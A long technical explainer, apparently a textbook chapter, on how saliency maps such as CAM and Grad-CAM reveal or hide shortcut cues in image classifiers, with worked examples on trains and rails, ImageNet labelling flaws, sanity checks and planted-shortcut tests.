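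Each cue then multiplies the odds of "train" by the ratio of its two frequencies, so the logarithms of these ratios add. Rails contribute $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$ and the detector $\ln(0.95/0.02) = 3.86$. Rails supply 43% of the total of 6.75. A missing cue counts against "train", with missing rails contributing $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$ and a detector that does not respond contributing $\ln(0.05/0.98) = -2.98$. The results for the four possible pictures are as follows.

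| In the picture | Log-odds of "train" | Probability of "train" |
|---|---|---|
| Train and rails | 6.75 | 99.9% |
| Train, no rails | 1.61 | 83% |
| Rails, no train | −0.09 | 48% |
| Neither | −5.23 | 0.5% |

Despite the 43%, the network gives the same answer in all four cases as the train detector alone would. The rails only shift the probabilities. The network can recognise a train without rails, to which it assigns a probability of 83%. It is weakest on empty track, where the probability is close to 50%.

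A heatmap doesn't show that the probability is 83% with the train alone and 48% with the rails alone. A CNN whose feature maps are zero when a cue is missing would produce the probabilities in the table if its bias were −5.23, the rails added 5.14 to the score and the train added 6.84. When both are in the picture, a CAM leaves out the bias and gives the rails 43% of the heat, and the software then removes the scale by stretching the colours. To find the two probabilities, a researcher has to remove the rails or the train from the picture and run the network again.

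### Water under boats

Rails are a shortcut in this example, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the thing the label names. A source tag printed on many horse photographs is another. Kolesnikov and Lampert measured how often such cues appear in the maps of a CNN trained on ImageNet. For each class, they collected the image regions its CAMs highlighted and grouped them by the network's intermediate-layer responses to them. Most classes had two groups. A person looked at heatmaps of each group on about a dozen training pictures and marked the group as the object or as something else, which took less than six hours for all 1,000 classes.

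In 182 classes, at least one group showed something other than the labelled object. The maps highlighted water for boats, dogs for muzzles, soldiers for rifles, flowers for bees and kitchens for ovens. When Kolesnikov and Lampert deleted the wrong groups from the maps, localisation accuracy for those 182 classes rose by 4.9 percentage points on average, from 42% to 80% for speedboats and from 32% to 60% for snowmobiles. In PASCAL VOC, which has only 20 classes, they found two such cases, boats and trains. A segmentation network built on the corrected maps overlapped more with the objects in test pictures, by 14.2 points for boats and 18.9 for trains.

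The network's responses did distinguish boats from water, since the two fell into separate groups, but nothing led it to count only the boat as "boat". For tennis rackets, the regions split into player, court and racket, and scenery raises the same difficulty in video. The study is limited because it used one type of network from the mid-2010s and based its verdict on each class on a quick look at a few pictures.

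Removing wrongly highlighted regions from the maps also made localisation worse for a few classes. Kolesnikov and Lampert suggest that a box around a whole person often overlaps a bath towel enough to count as correct, so a map that wrongly includes the person scores better. This is another reason not to use localisation to test whether a map is faithful.

### Why no threshold separates the duck from the lake

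Weakly supervised object localisation means finding objects with a network trained only on image-level labels, and CAM is its usual starting point. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues proved that these labels alone cannot solve the problem in general. They assume an ideal score map, in which each patch's score is the true probability of the label given what the patch shows. In their example, a duck's head scores 0.8, its body 0.7, the water 0.4, its feet 0.3 and dirt 0.1.

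Keeping only the patches above some threshold turns the map into an outline. A threshold of 0.35 includes the water but cuts off the feet, so any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water. A threshold can separate the object from the background only if every part of the object is at least as strong a sign of the label as every part of the background.

The train example fails this condition. With the frequencies above, a picture that contains rails shows a train with probability 0.90/0.95, or 95%. If windows are visible in 60% of train pictures and 10% of the others (buses and houses have them too), a picture with windows shows a train with probability 0.60/0.70, or 86%. So even a perfect map is hotter on the rails than on the train's windows.

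Choe and colleagues suggest adding pictures in which the feet take up more room than the water, or pictures of lakes without ducks. For trains, pictures of empty track would help. If rails appeared in half of the pictures without trains instead of 5%, the probability of a train given rails would fall to 64%, below the 86% for windows. A train without rails would then score 90% and rails without a train only 8%. This would happen without any change to the photographs of trains, so heat on the rails depends as much on what the other classes look like as on the trains.

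Zhu, She and colleagues (2021), in *Background-aware Classification Activation Map for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, attribute the heat on backgrounds to a lack of training pictures that show only background. Every training picture is labelled with some object, so the classifier learns only to tell one object from another. In their illustration, the map for "woodpecker" is hotter on the tree trunk than on the bird's tail. They acknowledge that using the trunk can make the classifier more accurate. As a remedy, they collect the features of likely background regions into a stand-in for a background picture and train a second classifier on it.

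Choe and colleagues attribute much of the apparent progress without such changes to how researchers chose their settings, above all the threshold that turns a heatmap into a box. Between 2016 and 2019, the best published figures rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on a set of bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Some researchers had tuned settings on the test pictures, and others had picked a threshold after looking at a few results. Both practices rely on information about where the objects are.

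Choe and colleagues then tuned every method on the same small set of pictures with marked objects and gave each its best threshold. Under these rules, the five newer methods made no major improvement on CAM. On ImageNet, a network trained on the ten marked pictures per class did better than all of them. A heatmap may therefore fit its object well because someone used marked objects to choose the method's settings.

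### One label for several objects

ImageNet's creators gathered pictures by typing class names into search engines, and the search term became the label. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) explains that paid workers then saw a grid of pictures with the description of one class, and selected those that contained such an object. Their instructions were to ignore clutter, and they did not know what the other classes were. A picture of a dog with a football could therefore enter the collection as either "terrier" or "soccer ball", depending on the search that found it. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that the creators removed duplicates only within a class, so the same photograph can appear under two labels.

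Tsipras and colleagues showed new annotators 10,000 pictures from the validation set, ten per class. For each picture, they asked the annotators to pick out every object and the main one from a short list of plausible classes. Of these pictures, 2,156 contained objects of more than one class. In 650 of those, most annotators chose a main object that didn't match the label.

The newest count, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, is higher. They relabelled the whole ImageNet validation set with seven trained annotators and suggestions from several AI models. They found several classes in 33.3% of the pictures, a wrong original label in about 12%, and no object from any of the 1,000 classes in 3.8%. This last group is the closest ImageNet has to pictures of pure background, but each picture in it is labelled as an object.

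Other counts differ because they follow different rules. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) obtained about 16% from an earlier set of corrected labels, and cites 30.0% from a check of 1,000 random pictures. Volkov and colleagues at first tried to mark every visible object, but gave up because the result depended on how hard each annotator looked. Their 33.3% covers only objects that stand out at first viewing and have an ImageNet class, which excludes rails, gravel and sky. The share of pictures with some unlabelled object must be much larger than a third.

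These figures come from validation images, but a network learns from training images. Tsipras and colleagues treat the validation set as a fair sample of the systematic faults because the same procedure produced both sets. Volkov and colleagues report that earlier work found differences between the two sets, so the percentages may not be exactly the same for the training images.

Training on such pictures can teach a classifier to treat an unlabelled object as evidence for the label. Volkov and colleagues found a suspension bridge and a cliff in one validation photograph labelled "pier". Suppose a network trains on a similar picture, also labelled "pier", and gives "suspension bridge" 50% and "pier" 10%. By the weight formula, the training step raises each active feature map's weight for "pier" in proportion to 0.9, the shortfall from 100%, and lowers its weight for "suspension bridge" in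 proportion to 0.5. The active maps include those that respond to the bridge's cables. After enough pictures like this, cables are evidence for "pier", and a faithful saliency map for "pier" will highlight them.

Tsipras and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Annotators often considered the military uniform the main object in those pictures, yet the models still predicted "pickelhaube", probably because they had learned that uniforms are common in pictures labelled "pickelhaube", whereas the helmet is rare in pictures labelled "military uniform". On the 650 pictures where people disagreed with the label, the models matched the label much more often than if they had named one of the objects at random.

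Such labels also make maps for wrong answers harder to interpret. On pictures with several objects, the models' accuracy fell by roughly 10%, but the drop almost vanished when Tsipras and colleagues counted the name of any object present as correct. Many of the apparent errors therefore named an object in the picture. A heatmap for such an answer may correctly mark an unlabelled object, even though the dataset counts the answer as wrong.

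Volkov and colleagues found that correcting labels raised the scores of ordinary ImageNet classifiers by up to 1.2% and those of multimodal language models by 5–6%. The gap is consistent with the idea that classifiers trained on ImageNet have learned how its images tend to be labelled as well as what the objects look like, though the two kinds of model differ in many other ways.

### Objects without a class of their own

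A CAM for class $c$ needs the weights $w_k^c$. If the network has no output class "lamp", those weights don't exist, so CAM can't produce a class map for lamps, even though the network may detect them. Grad-CAM has the same limit, because there is no lamp score to differentiate.

*Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014), published a year before the same team's CAM paper, showed that a CNN can learn to detect objects that are not labelled in its training images. The team trained a CNN on 2.4 million photographs, each labelled with one of 205 kinds of place, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery". For each of the 256 feature maps in the last convolutional stage, they collected the 60 image regions that produced the strongest responses and asked crowd workers what the regions had in common. Fifteen feature maps responded to buildings, 9 to people and 6 to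 lamps, each to a different type of lamp.

Zhou and colleagues then compared the number of feature maps that responded to each object with two measures from a separate set of fully annotated scenes. The number correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was, and at 0.84 with how often it was the most useful object for telling kinds of scene apart. A network therefore seems to learn an unlabelled object mainly when the object helps to predict the labels. The evidence is a correlation across object types in one network, and 115 of its 256 feature maps did not respond to objects at all.

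The team also tested whether the network needed the objects. Starting from a correctly classified photograph with known object outlines, they removed one segment at a time, always the one whose removal lowered the score least, until the classification failed. The last correctly classified version contained the bed in 87% of bedrooms, a bookcase in 96% of bookshops and paintings in 81% of art galleries. Intervening on the image in this way can reveal that a network relies on an object for which it has no class.

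Saliency maps can show some of this, but only indirectly. The lamp feature map on its own shows where the network responds to lamps, but not how much they count towards any answer. The CAM for "bedroom" includes the lamp map, multiplied by its weight for "bedroom" and added to the weighted maps for beds, curtains and everything else. A cool lamp in that CAM might mean that the network failed to detect the lamp, or that it detected the lamp but gave it little weight, as it would if lamps were equally common in bedrooms and living rooms.

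### Two classes with nearly the same map

When both objects do have a class, one would expect their maps to differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE* on pictures that four CNNs had classified correctly. For each picture, they drew one map for the network's top answer and another for its runner-up, then measured the overlap between the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each. A method passed if a statistical test showed that the typical overlap was below half. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet but failed on ResNet, VGG and ConvNeXt.

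Even the pass on DenseNet depended on the choice of layer. Williamson and colleagues first took the maps from the network's final convolution. When they used the normalisation layer just before pooling instead, Grad-CAM failed there too. They attribute the difference to the final convolution's sparse responses, with fewer than 20 active feature maps per class. But in a DenseNet-201 that convolution supplies only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the pooling step, and it accounts for a small part of the score. Grad-CAM comes closest to dividing the score exactly at the normalisation layer, where it fails the test.

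A failure on this test need not mean that the maps are unfaithful. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so the runner-up is often a close relative of the top answer, and heat on the same dog is then right for both. Even so, a pair of faithful maps can hide what decided between the two classes. Return to the train photograph and add a class "tram", with weight 2.1 for bodywork and 0.7 for rails. The two CAMs are

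$$M_{\text{train}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 4 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{tram}} = \begin{pmatrix} 8.4 & 4.2 \\ 0 & 2.8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After rescaling, both are hottest on the front of the engine and half as hot on the carriages. A reader would probably say that the engine decided the matter. The scores are 4 for "train" and 3.85 for "tram", and subtracting the grids gives

$$M_{\text{train}} - M_{\text{tram}} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.4 & -0.2 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

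The bodywork slightly favours "tram", and only the rails favour "train". Without the rails, the scores would be 3 for "train" and 3.15 for "tram", so the answer would change to "tram". The unlabelled rails therefore decided the classification, but nobody would suspect this from either map.

CASE, the method Williamson and colleagues propose, works on a similar principle. It takes the gradient for the target class and removes the part that lies in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. On VGG, however, covering the pixels ranked highest by two older methods, LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, reduced the network's confidence more than covering those ranked highest by CASE. Williamson and colleagues expect this where classes share much of their evidence, because a contrastive map leaves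 out the shared part. Such a map explains why the network chose "train" over "tram", but it can be a poor guide to why the "train" score was high.

Some methods can separate two objects in one picture. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduced SEAMS, which searches for the smallest set of pixels that preserves a chosen output when blurred and distorted copies of the picture replace the rest. In one example, a vision transformer gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The SEAMS mask for "ice cream" covered the white scoop and the mask for "chocolate sauce" covered the brown drizzle, with each mask limited to about 1.5% of the picture.

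The sundae doesn't contradict the results on CNNs, because it is a single example, the network is a transformer, and the two foods are in different places, whereas the evidence for two breeds of terrier is in the same pixels. A SEAMS mask also marks enough evidence to keep the output, not all the evidence the network used. In a picture of many strawberries, it tends to cover only one or a few, so a blank area may still matter.

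The class probability also depends on what replaces the pixels outside the mask. For a photograph of a coucal, a kind of bird, it was 1.00 when the rest of the picture was blurred but only 0.26 when the rest was plain grey. Blurred surroundings can still show water or foliage, so a mask that leaves out the background doesn't prove that the network ignored it.

### The same heatmap from opposite causes

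When a network recognises trains by the rails, a faithful saliency map highlights the rails. A faulty map of a network that relies on the train itself can look exactly the same.

Keep the two feature maps of the train photograph, with bodywork along the top and rails at the bottom right. One network ends in global average pooling and gives "train" a weight of 0 for bodywork and 4 for rails, so its score is 4 × 1 = 4. The other ends in a dense layer, with one weight per cell:

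$$W^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its score is also 4, all of it from the front of the engine at the top left. The weight for rails at the bottom right is zero. Grad-CAM averages the weights of each feature map, which gives 0 for bodywork and 0.25 for rails, so it marks only the rails, as it does for the pooling network. After rescaling, the two heatmaps are identical, but erasing the responses to the engine or the rails affects the two networks in opposite ways.

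| Network | Whole picture | Rails erased | Engine erased | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling layer | 4 | 0 | 4 | rails only |
| Dense layer | 4 | 4 | 0 | rails only |

The pooling network needs different training data, such as pictures of empty track under another label. The dense network doesn't rely on the rails, so it needs a different saliency map rather than retraining. HiResCAM would put all the heat on the engine.

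Erasing responses inside a small invented network is easy. Removing the rails from a photograph means putting something in their place, and the coucal example shows how much the choice of replacement can change the score. A grey rectangle under a train is unlike anything in the training pictures, so a fall in the score could come from the missing rails or from the rectangle. Painting in plausible gravel avoids the rectangle but may leave a hint of track. A photograph of the same engine on a museum floor would be better evidence, if one exists.

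## Tests in which the right answer is known in advance

A saliency map that marks the rails is hard to check, because nobody knows for certain what the network used. Researchers can avoid this problem by designing tests whose answer they know in advance. In the masked VGG16, weights set to zero kept part of the picture from affecting the score, so any heat there was an error. More often, researchers leave the network unchanged and arrange the training pictures so that only one thing in them predicts the label. This gives less certainty, because a network can still respond to things that don't help it predict the label. The best-known test, which also takes the least work, starts from an untrained network.

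### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested how a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. They took Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, replaced the weights of its top layer with random numbers and drew the map again. They then did the same to each block below in turn, through 17 stages, until no learned weights remained. They also randomised single layers on their own. To compare maps, they measured how well the rankings of pixels by saliency agreed (Spearman correlation) and used two measures of structural similarity. They ran the same test on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothes.

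In a companion test, they instead shuffled the labels of the training pictures at random and trained a network until it got more than 95% of them right, which it could do only by memorising. The network did no better than guessing on new pictures. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight in the network was random. Guided Backpropagation computes the input gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, which gives cleaner outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies those outlines by the Grad-CAM heatmap. An edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces very similar pictures without a network.

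It is easy to see how an untrained network can draw outlines. Take a filter with the random weights (2, −1), slide it along a row of pixels, apply the ReLU and add up the results. Let the row be 1, 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5, 5. The response is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1 among the dark pixels and 2 × 5 − 5 = 5 among the bright ones. At the border it is 2 × 1 − 5 = −3, which the ReLU turns into zero. Leaving out the two end pixels, the gradients of the total are

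$$1,\quad 1,\quad -1,\quad 2,\quad 1,\quad 1.$$

The gradient values are the same everywhere except at the two pixels beside the border. Adebayo and colleagues make the general argument for filters of 3 by 3 pixels. The plain gradient still passes their test, because different random weights give different values.

Integrated Gradients and a simpler related method, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel value, can still show the object after the network is scrambled, even though the signed values in the map change. Suppose six pixels across the stroke of a digit on a black background have the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0. A trained network might have the gradients 0.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, −0.4, and a scrambled one −0.6, 0.8, −0.7, 0.4, 0.2, −0.1. Multiplying by the pixel values gives 0, 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0, 0 for the trained network and 0, 0, −0.7, 0.4, 0, 0 for the scrambled one. If the software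 colours pixels by absolute size, both maps show only the stroke. Similarly, in Inception v3 the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks were scrambled, although the correlation between the signed values of the original and new maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports that layer-wise relevance propagation also gave a map with the structure of the bird for a scrambled VGG network.

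### What a pass is worth

Adebayo and colleagues offered their tests as a way to reject methods, but later papers have sometimes treated passing them as evidence that a method works. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) finds that its maps correlate weakly with those of a scrambled copy of the network, and concludes that the marked regions are "indeed what the model sees". That doesn't follow, because a method can pass both tests and still produce worthless maps. For example, a method could fill the heatmap with random dots, using the network's weights as the random seed. It would pass because any change to the weights would produce an entirely new pattern. Grad-CAM is a less artificial example. It passed in 2018 but still highlighted the part of the picture that the masked VGG16 could not use.

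Even Grad-CAM's pass depends somewhat on how similarity is measured. On one structural measure, its maps for Inception v3 kept much of their structure after the weights were scrambled, as did those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are always a few smooth blobs. Scrambling may also do more than erase what the network learned. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier, in which case part of the drop in similarity would come from noise.

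The failures are also open to dispute. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out that a picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit. An untrained network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, and a trained one because the digit determines the label. If the two maps look alike, the cause may be the task rather than the method. They suspect the same problem in ImageNet, where the labelled object is often alone in the middle of the image.

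Their remedy is to compare trained and untrained networks over several tasks. For a picture $x$, they define the effect of training on the map as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x),$$

where $S$ is the map, $M_t$ a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ an untrained network, and the last factor the probability that a picture like $x$ belongs to task $t$. If the sum contains only ordinary tasks, this is the 2018 test again. Yona and Greenfeld added a task in which they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from half ones. On whole digits, the Guided Backpropagation maps of this network looked quite different from those of an untrained one. By this standard the method passes.

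Both claims can be right. Guided Backpropagation does depend on the network for some tasks. But with an ordinary photograph and an ordinary classifier, the situation Adebayo and colleagues tested, its map would look much the same if the network had learned nothing. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test, when done carefully, may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones, since both of the methods they tried now pass it.

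### An espresso beside a baboon

In a small test in the same paper, Yona and Greenfeld joined pairs of small ImageNet pictures side by side. One picture in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso and banana, and the other from a second group of five that included baboon and payphone. The pair's label was always the class of the picture from the first group, and either picture could be on the left. The picture from the second group therefore showed an unlabelled object that gave no information about the label.

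A ResNet-18 trained on images that each paired two objects, with a label for only one of them, reached an accuracy of about 77%. For an espresso paired with a baboon and labelled "espresso", the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the espresso and not the baboon. The maps for an untrained network, and for one trained on ImageNet but not on the pairs, highlighted both halves. In a similar test with digits and added shapes, one network learned to name the digit and another the shape, each with 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it had learned to name.

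So a map can leave an unlabelled object dark when the network doesn't use it. The evidence is only a few example pictures, with no error rate, and the network got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong. For those pairs the right map is unknown, because the network may well have used the baboon. The pairing was also random, so the result doesn't carry over to rails, which appear with nearly every train.

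### A white square in the corner

One can test whether a saliency map exposes a shortcut by planting one in the training data. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook produced with an AI model, does this with 300 training pictures of cats and 300 of automobiles. Birchfield added a white square of 5 by 5 pixels to the top left corner of every automobile picture but no cat picture. One network learned from these pictures, and a second learned from the same pictures without the square. Birchfield then counted how often the hottest point of a map fell inside the corner.

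| Network, test pictures | Accuracy | Input gradient peaks in corner | Grad-CAM peaks in corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without the square, marked pictures | 83.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained with the square, marked pictures | 98.0% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained with the square, clean pictures | 63.0% | 56% | 92% |

The corner covers 25 of the 1,024 pixels, so a random peak would land there about 2.4% of the time. On marked pictures, both methods expose the shortcut almost every time. This test is easy because the cue is small, bright, always in the same place and present in the picture. All the shares are multiples of 4%, which would fit a sample of only 25 or 50 pictures.

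The two methods disagree on clean pictures. If Grad-CAM peaks in the corner on 92% of them and the input gradient on 56%, then on at least 36% of the pictures Grad-CAM peaks in the corner and the gradient peaks elsewhere. Without the table, a reader who drew both maps for one photograph would have no way to choose between them. Agreement between two methods would also be weak evidence that they are right, because similar methods can go wrong together. In the scrambling tests on Inception v3, the similarity curves of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input coincided, which is unsurprising since both multiply by the pixel values.

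Birchfield treats the 92% as a strength of Grad-CAM because it points to the shortcut even when the square is missing. That is fair for a reader who knows about the square, but anyone else would see a map with heat on an empty patch of sky or road and naturally conclude that the method had failed.

It is harder to say whether Grad-CAM has misfired. The network ends in global pooling. If that pooling takes averages, Grad-CAM equals CAM, and the empty corner really did add more to the score than any other place. This could happen because CNNs usually surround a picture with zeros before applying their filters. A filter that learned to respond to a white square against the edge might also respond weakly to the edge itself. Birchfield does not test this guess. One way to test it would be to cover the corner of the clean pictures with a piece from elsewhere in the same photograph and run the network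 again.

### A cause that is not in the picture

Bacha and George (2025) got the opposite result in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows, with a red square in the bottom right corner of the sheep training pictures. The test pictures had no square, and the network often misclassified the sheep as cows. For one misclassified picture, Grad-CAM marked mainly the sheep.

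The network gave the wrong answer for this sheep because the red square was missing, and no part of the photograph corresponds to a missing square. A reader of that map would probably conclude instead that something about the sheep, perhaps an odd coat or posture, looks like a cow.

A CAM cannot highlight a cue that is missing from the picture, even when its absence changes the answer. Suppose a network has one feature map for the animal and one for the square, and each averages 1 when its cue is present and is zero everywhere when it is absent. Let "sheep" have weight 1 for the animal and 3 for the square, and let "cow" have weight 2 for the animal and 0 for the square. A sheep with the square scores 4 for "sheep" and 2 for "cow". Without the square, "sheep" falls to 1 and "cow" stays at 2, so the answer becomes "cow". The square's feature map now adds nothing to either CAM, so both lie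 entirely on the animal. Subtracting one from the other, which exposed the rails in the choice between "train" and "tram", gives another map of the animal.

Occlusion can't help either, because the image has no red square to cover. Pasting one into the corner would change the network's answer back to "sheep", but only someone who already suspected the square would try that.

Bacha and George's solution is to look at the training pictures instead. For a given test picture, they work out how a training step on it would change the network's weights, and do the same for each training picture. The closeness of the two directions is the influence score:

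$$S(z_{\text{train}}, z_{\text{test}}) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{test}}),\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{\text{train}})\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss. A high score means that learning from the training picture would also reduce the error on the test picture, and a strongly negative one that it would increase it. They then take the gradient of this score with respect to the pixels of the training picture, which gives a saliency map of the training picture for that particular test picture. For the misread sheep, the most influential training pictures were sheep with the red square, and the heat lay on the square.

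They tested these maps by altering the training pictures. For 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures, they kept only the training picture's pixels that the map scored highest, replaced the rest with an average value and trained the network for one more step. Keeping the top 10% of pixels reduced the error on the test picture by 0.073 more than keeping a random 10%. An advantage remained when they kept up to 60% of the pixels, but at 70% it was too small to tell from chance.

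The sheep example is a single picture, so it shows that Grad-CAM can miss an absent cause but not how often it does. Bacha and George also varied the strength of the shortcut. They put a coloured square on a growing share of dog pictures, from none to all, and trained a network to tell dogs, ships and automobiles apart. As the share grew, the network soon misclassified ships with the square as dogs, though it still recognised dogs without the square until nearly every training dog had one. A network trained on a mixture can therefore recognise the animal and still misclassify other pictures because of the square. In maps of the training pictures, the share of heat inside the square rose with the share of marked dogs, though each point is based on only five test pictures.

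The method needs the training data, which people using somebody else's network often don't have. It also needs a person who can recognise the marked region as a shortcut. A red square is easy to recognise as one, but rails in a train picture look as though they belong there.

### Sorting a thousand heatmaps

If the cue appears in only some pictures, it may help to examine many maps together. The standard example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. Heat on a corner might look like an accident in a single map, but it is hard to overlook when a whole group among hundreds of horse maps has heat in the same corner.

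Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy, is a method from 2019 for finding such groups. It draws a map for every picture, often by layer-wise relevance propagation, and measures the similarity of each pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$, for example by

$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This similarity equals 1 for identical maps and approaches 0 as they diverge, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly it falls. The method then places pictures with similar maps close together, and a person or a clustering program marks the groups. Ideally, each group corresponds to one way the network reaches its answer.

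Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods for finding shortcuts on data where the shortcut was known. In their simplest dataset, the label depended on the brightness of a small red square, but the brightness of the background also matched the label in 98% of the 1,000 pictures. The network scored 97.5% on held-out pictures with the same bias and 51.1% on a balanced set, so it relied almost entirely on the background. SpRAy sorted these pictures almost perfectly by background.

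The results were worse when the shortcut was less obvious. In one set of face photographs, the task was to recognise a smile, and a watermark was usually bolder on smiling faces. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces into the group with a bold watermark, but only six of them (20%) belonged there. When the task was to recognise hair colour and the shortcut was gender, no setting gave usable groups. Each small group was deliberately limited to about ten pictures to make the test hard, and the method might do better with more.

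Some groups formed around cues that nobody had planted. On tissue slides from two hospitals, SpRAy picked out slides with a black bar across them, all from one class. Faces fell into groups by background colour. The network may really have used these cues as shortcuts, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to check this. Planting a cue makes the right answer known for that cue only, and real photographs contain others.

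The look of the maps also did not predict their usefulness. On the faces, maps that made sense to a person did not necessarily lead to good groups, while unattractive maps of the red squares often did. Automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand after trying many settings. They could recognise a good result because they knew what they had planted, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could reproduce it.

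A newer method, OSCAR, tests for a shortcut that researchers already suspect. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) suspected that a network trained to recognise blond hair was using gender, so they trained three networks. The one under audit learned from 10,000 faces in which all but 25 of the blond people were women and all but 25 of the others were men. A baseline learned the same task from faces in which hair colour and gender were roughly unrelated. The third network learned to predict gender.

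For each network, they drew Grad-CAM maps of 1,000 test pictures, cut every map into blocks and ranked the blocks by average heat. The median rank of each block over all the pictures gave one ranking per network. Some agreement between the audited network and the gender network is to be expected, since both examine faces. The authors therefore used the baseline's ranking to predict each of the other two, kept only the part that it could not predict, and correlated the leftovers:

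$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}(e_{\text{audited}},\, e_{\text{gender}}).$$

With blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, the correlation was 0.96 for a ResNet-50 on the faces. It was 0.91 on chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lungs and the suspected shortcut was the patient's sex. When Achara and colleagues raised the share of exceptions to the shortcut to 40% of the training pictures, the correlation fell below zero for the faces and towards zero for the X-rays, as it should if it measures reliance on the shortcut.

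They also found that gender could be read from the baseline's internal activations nearly as well as from those of the audited network. So a network can contain information about an unlabelled attribute without relying on it much for its answer. OSCAR's correlation distinguished the two networks, but the test of internal activations did not.

The most persuasive evidence that the maps found the right places comes from an intervention. Achara and colleagues turned down the responses in blocks that agreed with the gender network and turned up those that agreed with the baseline. For the ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy in the worst-served group, such as blond men, rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When they shuffled the blocks to other positions, accuracy averaged 21.1%. The same intervention raised Inception v3's accuracy only from 17.2% to 38.0%. On X-rays, accuracy changed little, from 25.9% to 30.3%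 for one network and from 34.6% to 33.4% for the other. Achara and colleagues think this may be because fluid does not always lie in the same place.

OSCAR also assumes that the pictures line up, so that a block near the bottom holds a chin in every face. Photographs of trains do not line up, since rails may run across the bottom of one and up the side of the next. The method also needs a label for the suspected cue in every picture. To use it on trains, someone would have to record which photographs contain rails, then find enough train photographs without rails to train the baseline.

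## Video frames treated as still pictures

The simplest way to classify video is to cut every clip into frames and train an ordinary CNN on them as if they were separate photographs. The saliency methods need no change, but the training data differ from a collection of photographs. Every frame gets the label of its clip, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A fixed camera also puts the same fence and trees in the same pixels of every frame, so the network can learn to use the fence to classify the clip.

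### Nine hundred frames with one label

A 30-second clip labelled "playing tennis" has 900 frames at 30 frames a second. If a player with a racket is in view for 5 seconds and the camera shows only the court for the rest, 150 frames show someone playing tennis. The other 750 (83%) are labelled with an action they don't show.

Each training step raises a feature map's weight for the labelled class in proportion to the map's average response. Suppose one feature map responds to rackets and another to the court, and each averages 1 when its cue is in the frame and 0 otherwise. Both weights start at zero, only the last layer learns, and the steps are small. If the racket appears in 150 frames of the clip and the court in 900, one pass through the clip raises the racket map's weight 150 times and the court map's 900 times. In a frame that shows both, the court map then contributes 86% of the "playing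 tennis" score, and a faithful CAM puts the same share of its heat on the court.

Frames with other labels lower the weights again. If the training data also contained 900 frames of the same court labelled "interview", the court's gains would roughly cancel, and only the racket would keep its weight. Training therefore increases the weight of whatever stays in view throughout a clip and seldom appears under other labels. Tennis courts probably meet that condition, and so does a sponsor's board that appears in only one clip.

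A map drawn on one of the 750 frames can't mark the racket, because the frame doesn't contain one. If the map marks the court, it may correctly show what the network uses. Measuring accuracy won't reveal the problem either, since anyone who scores the frames against the clip label will count "playing tennis" as the right answer for an empty court.

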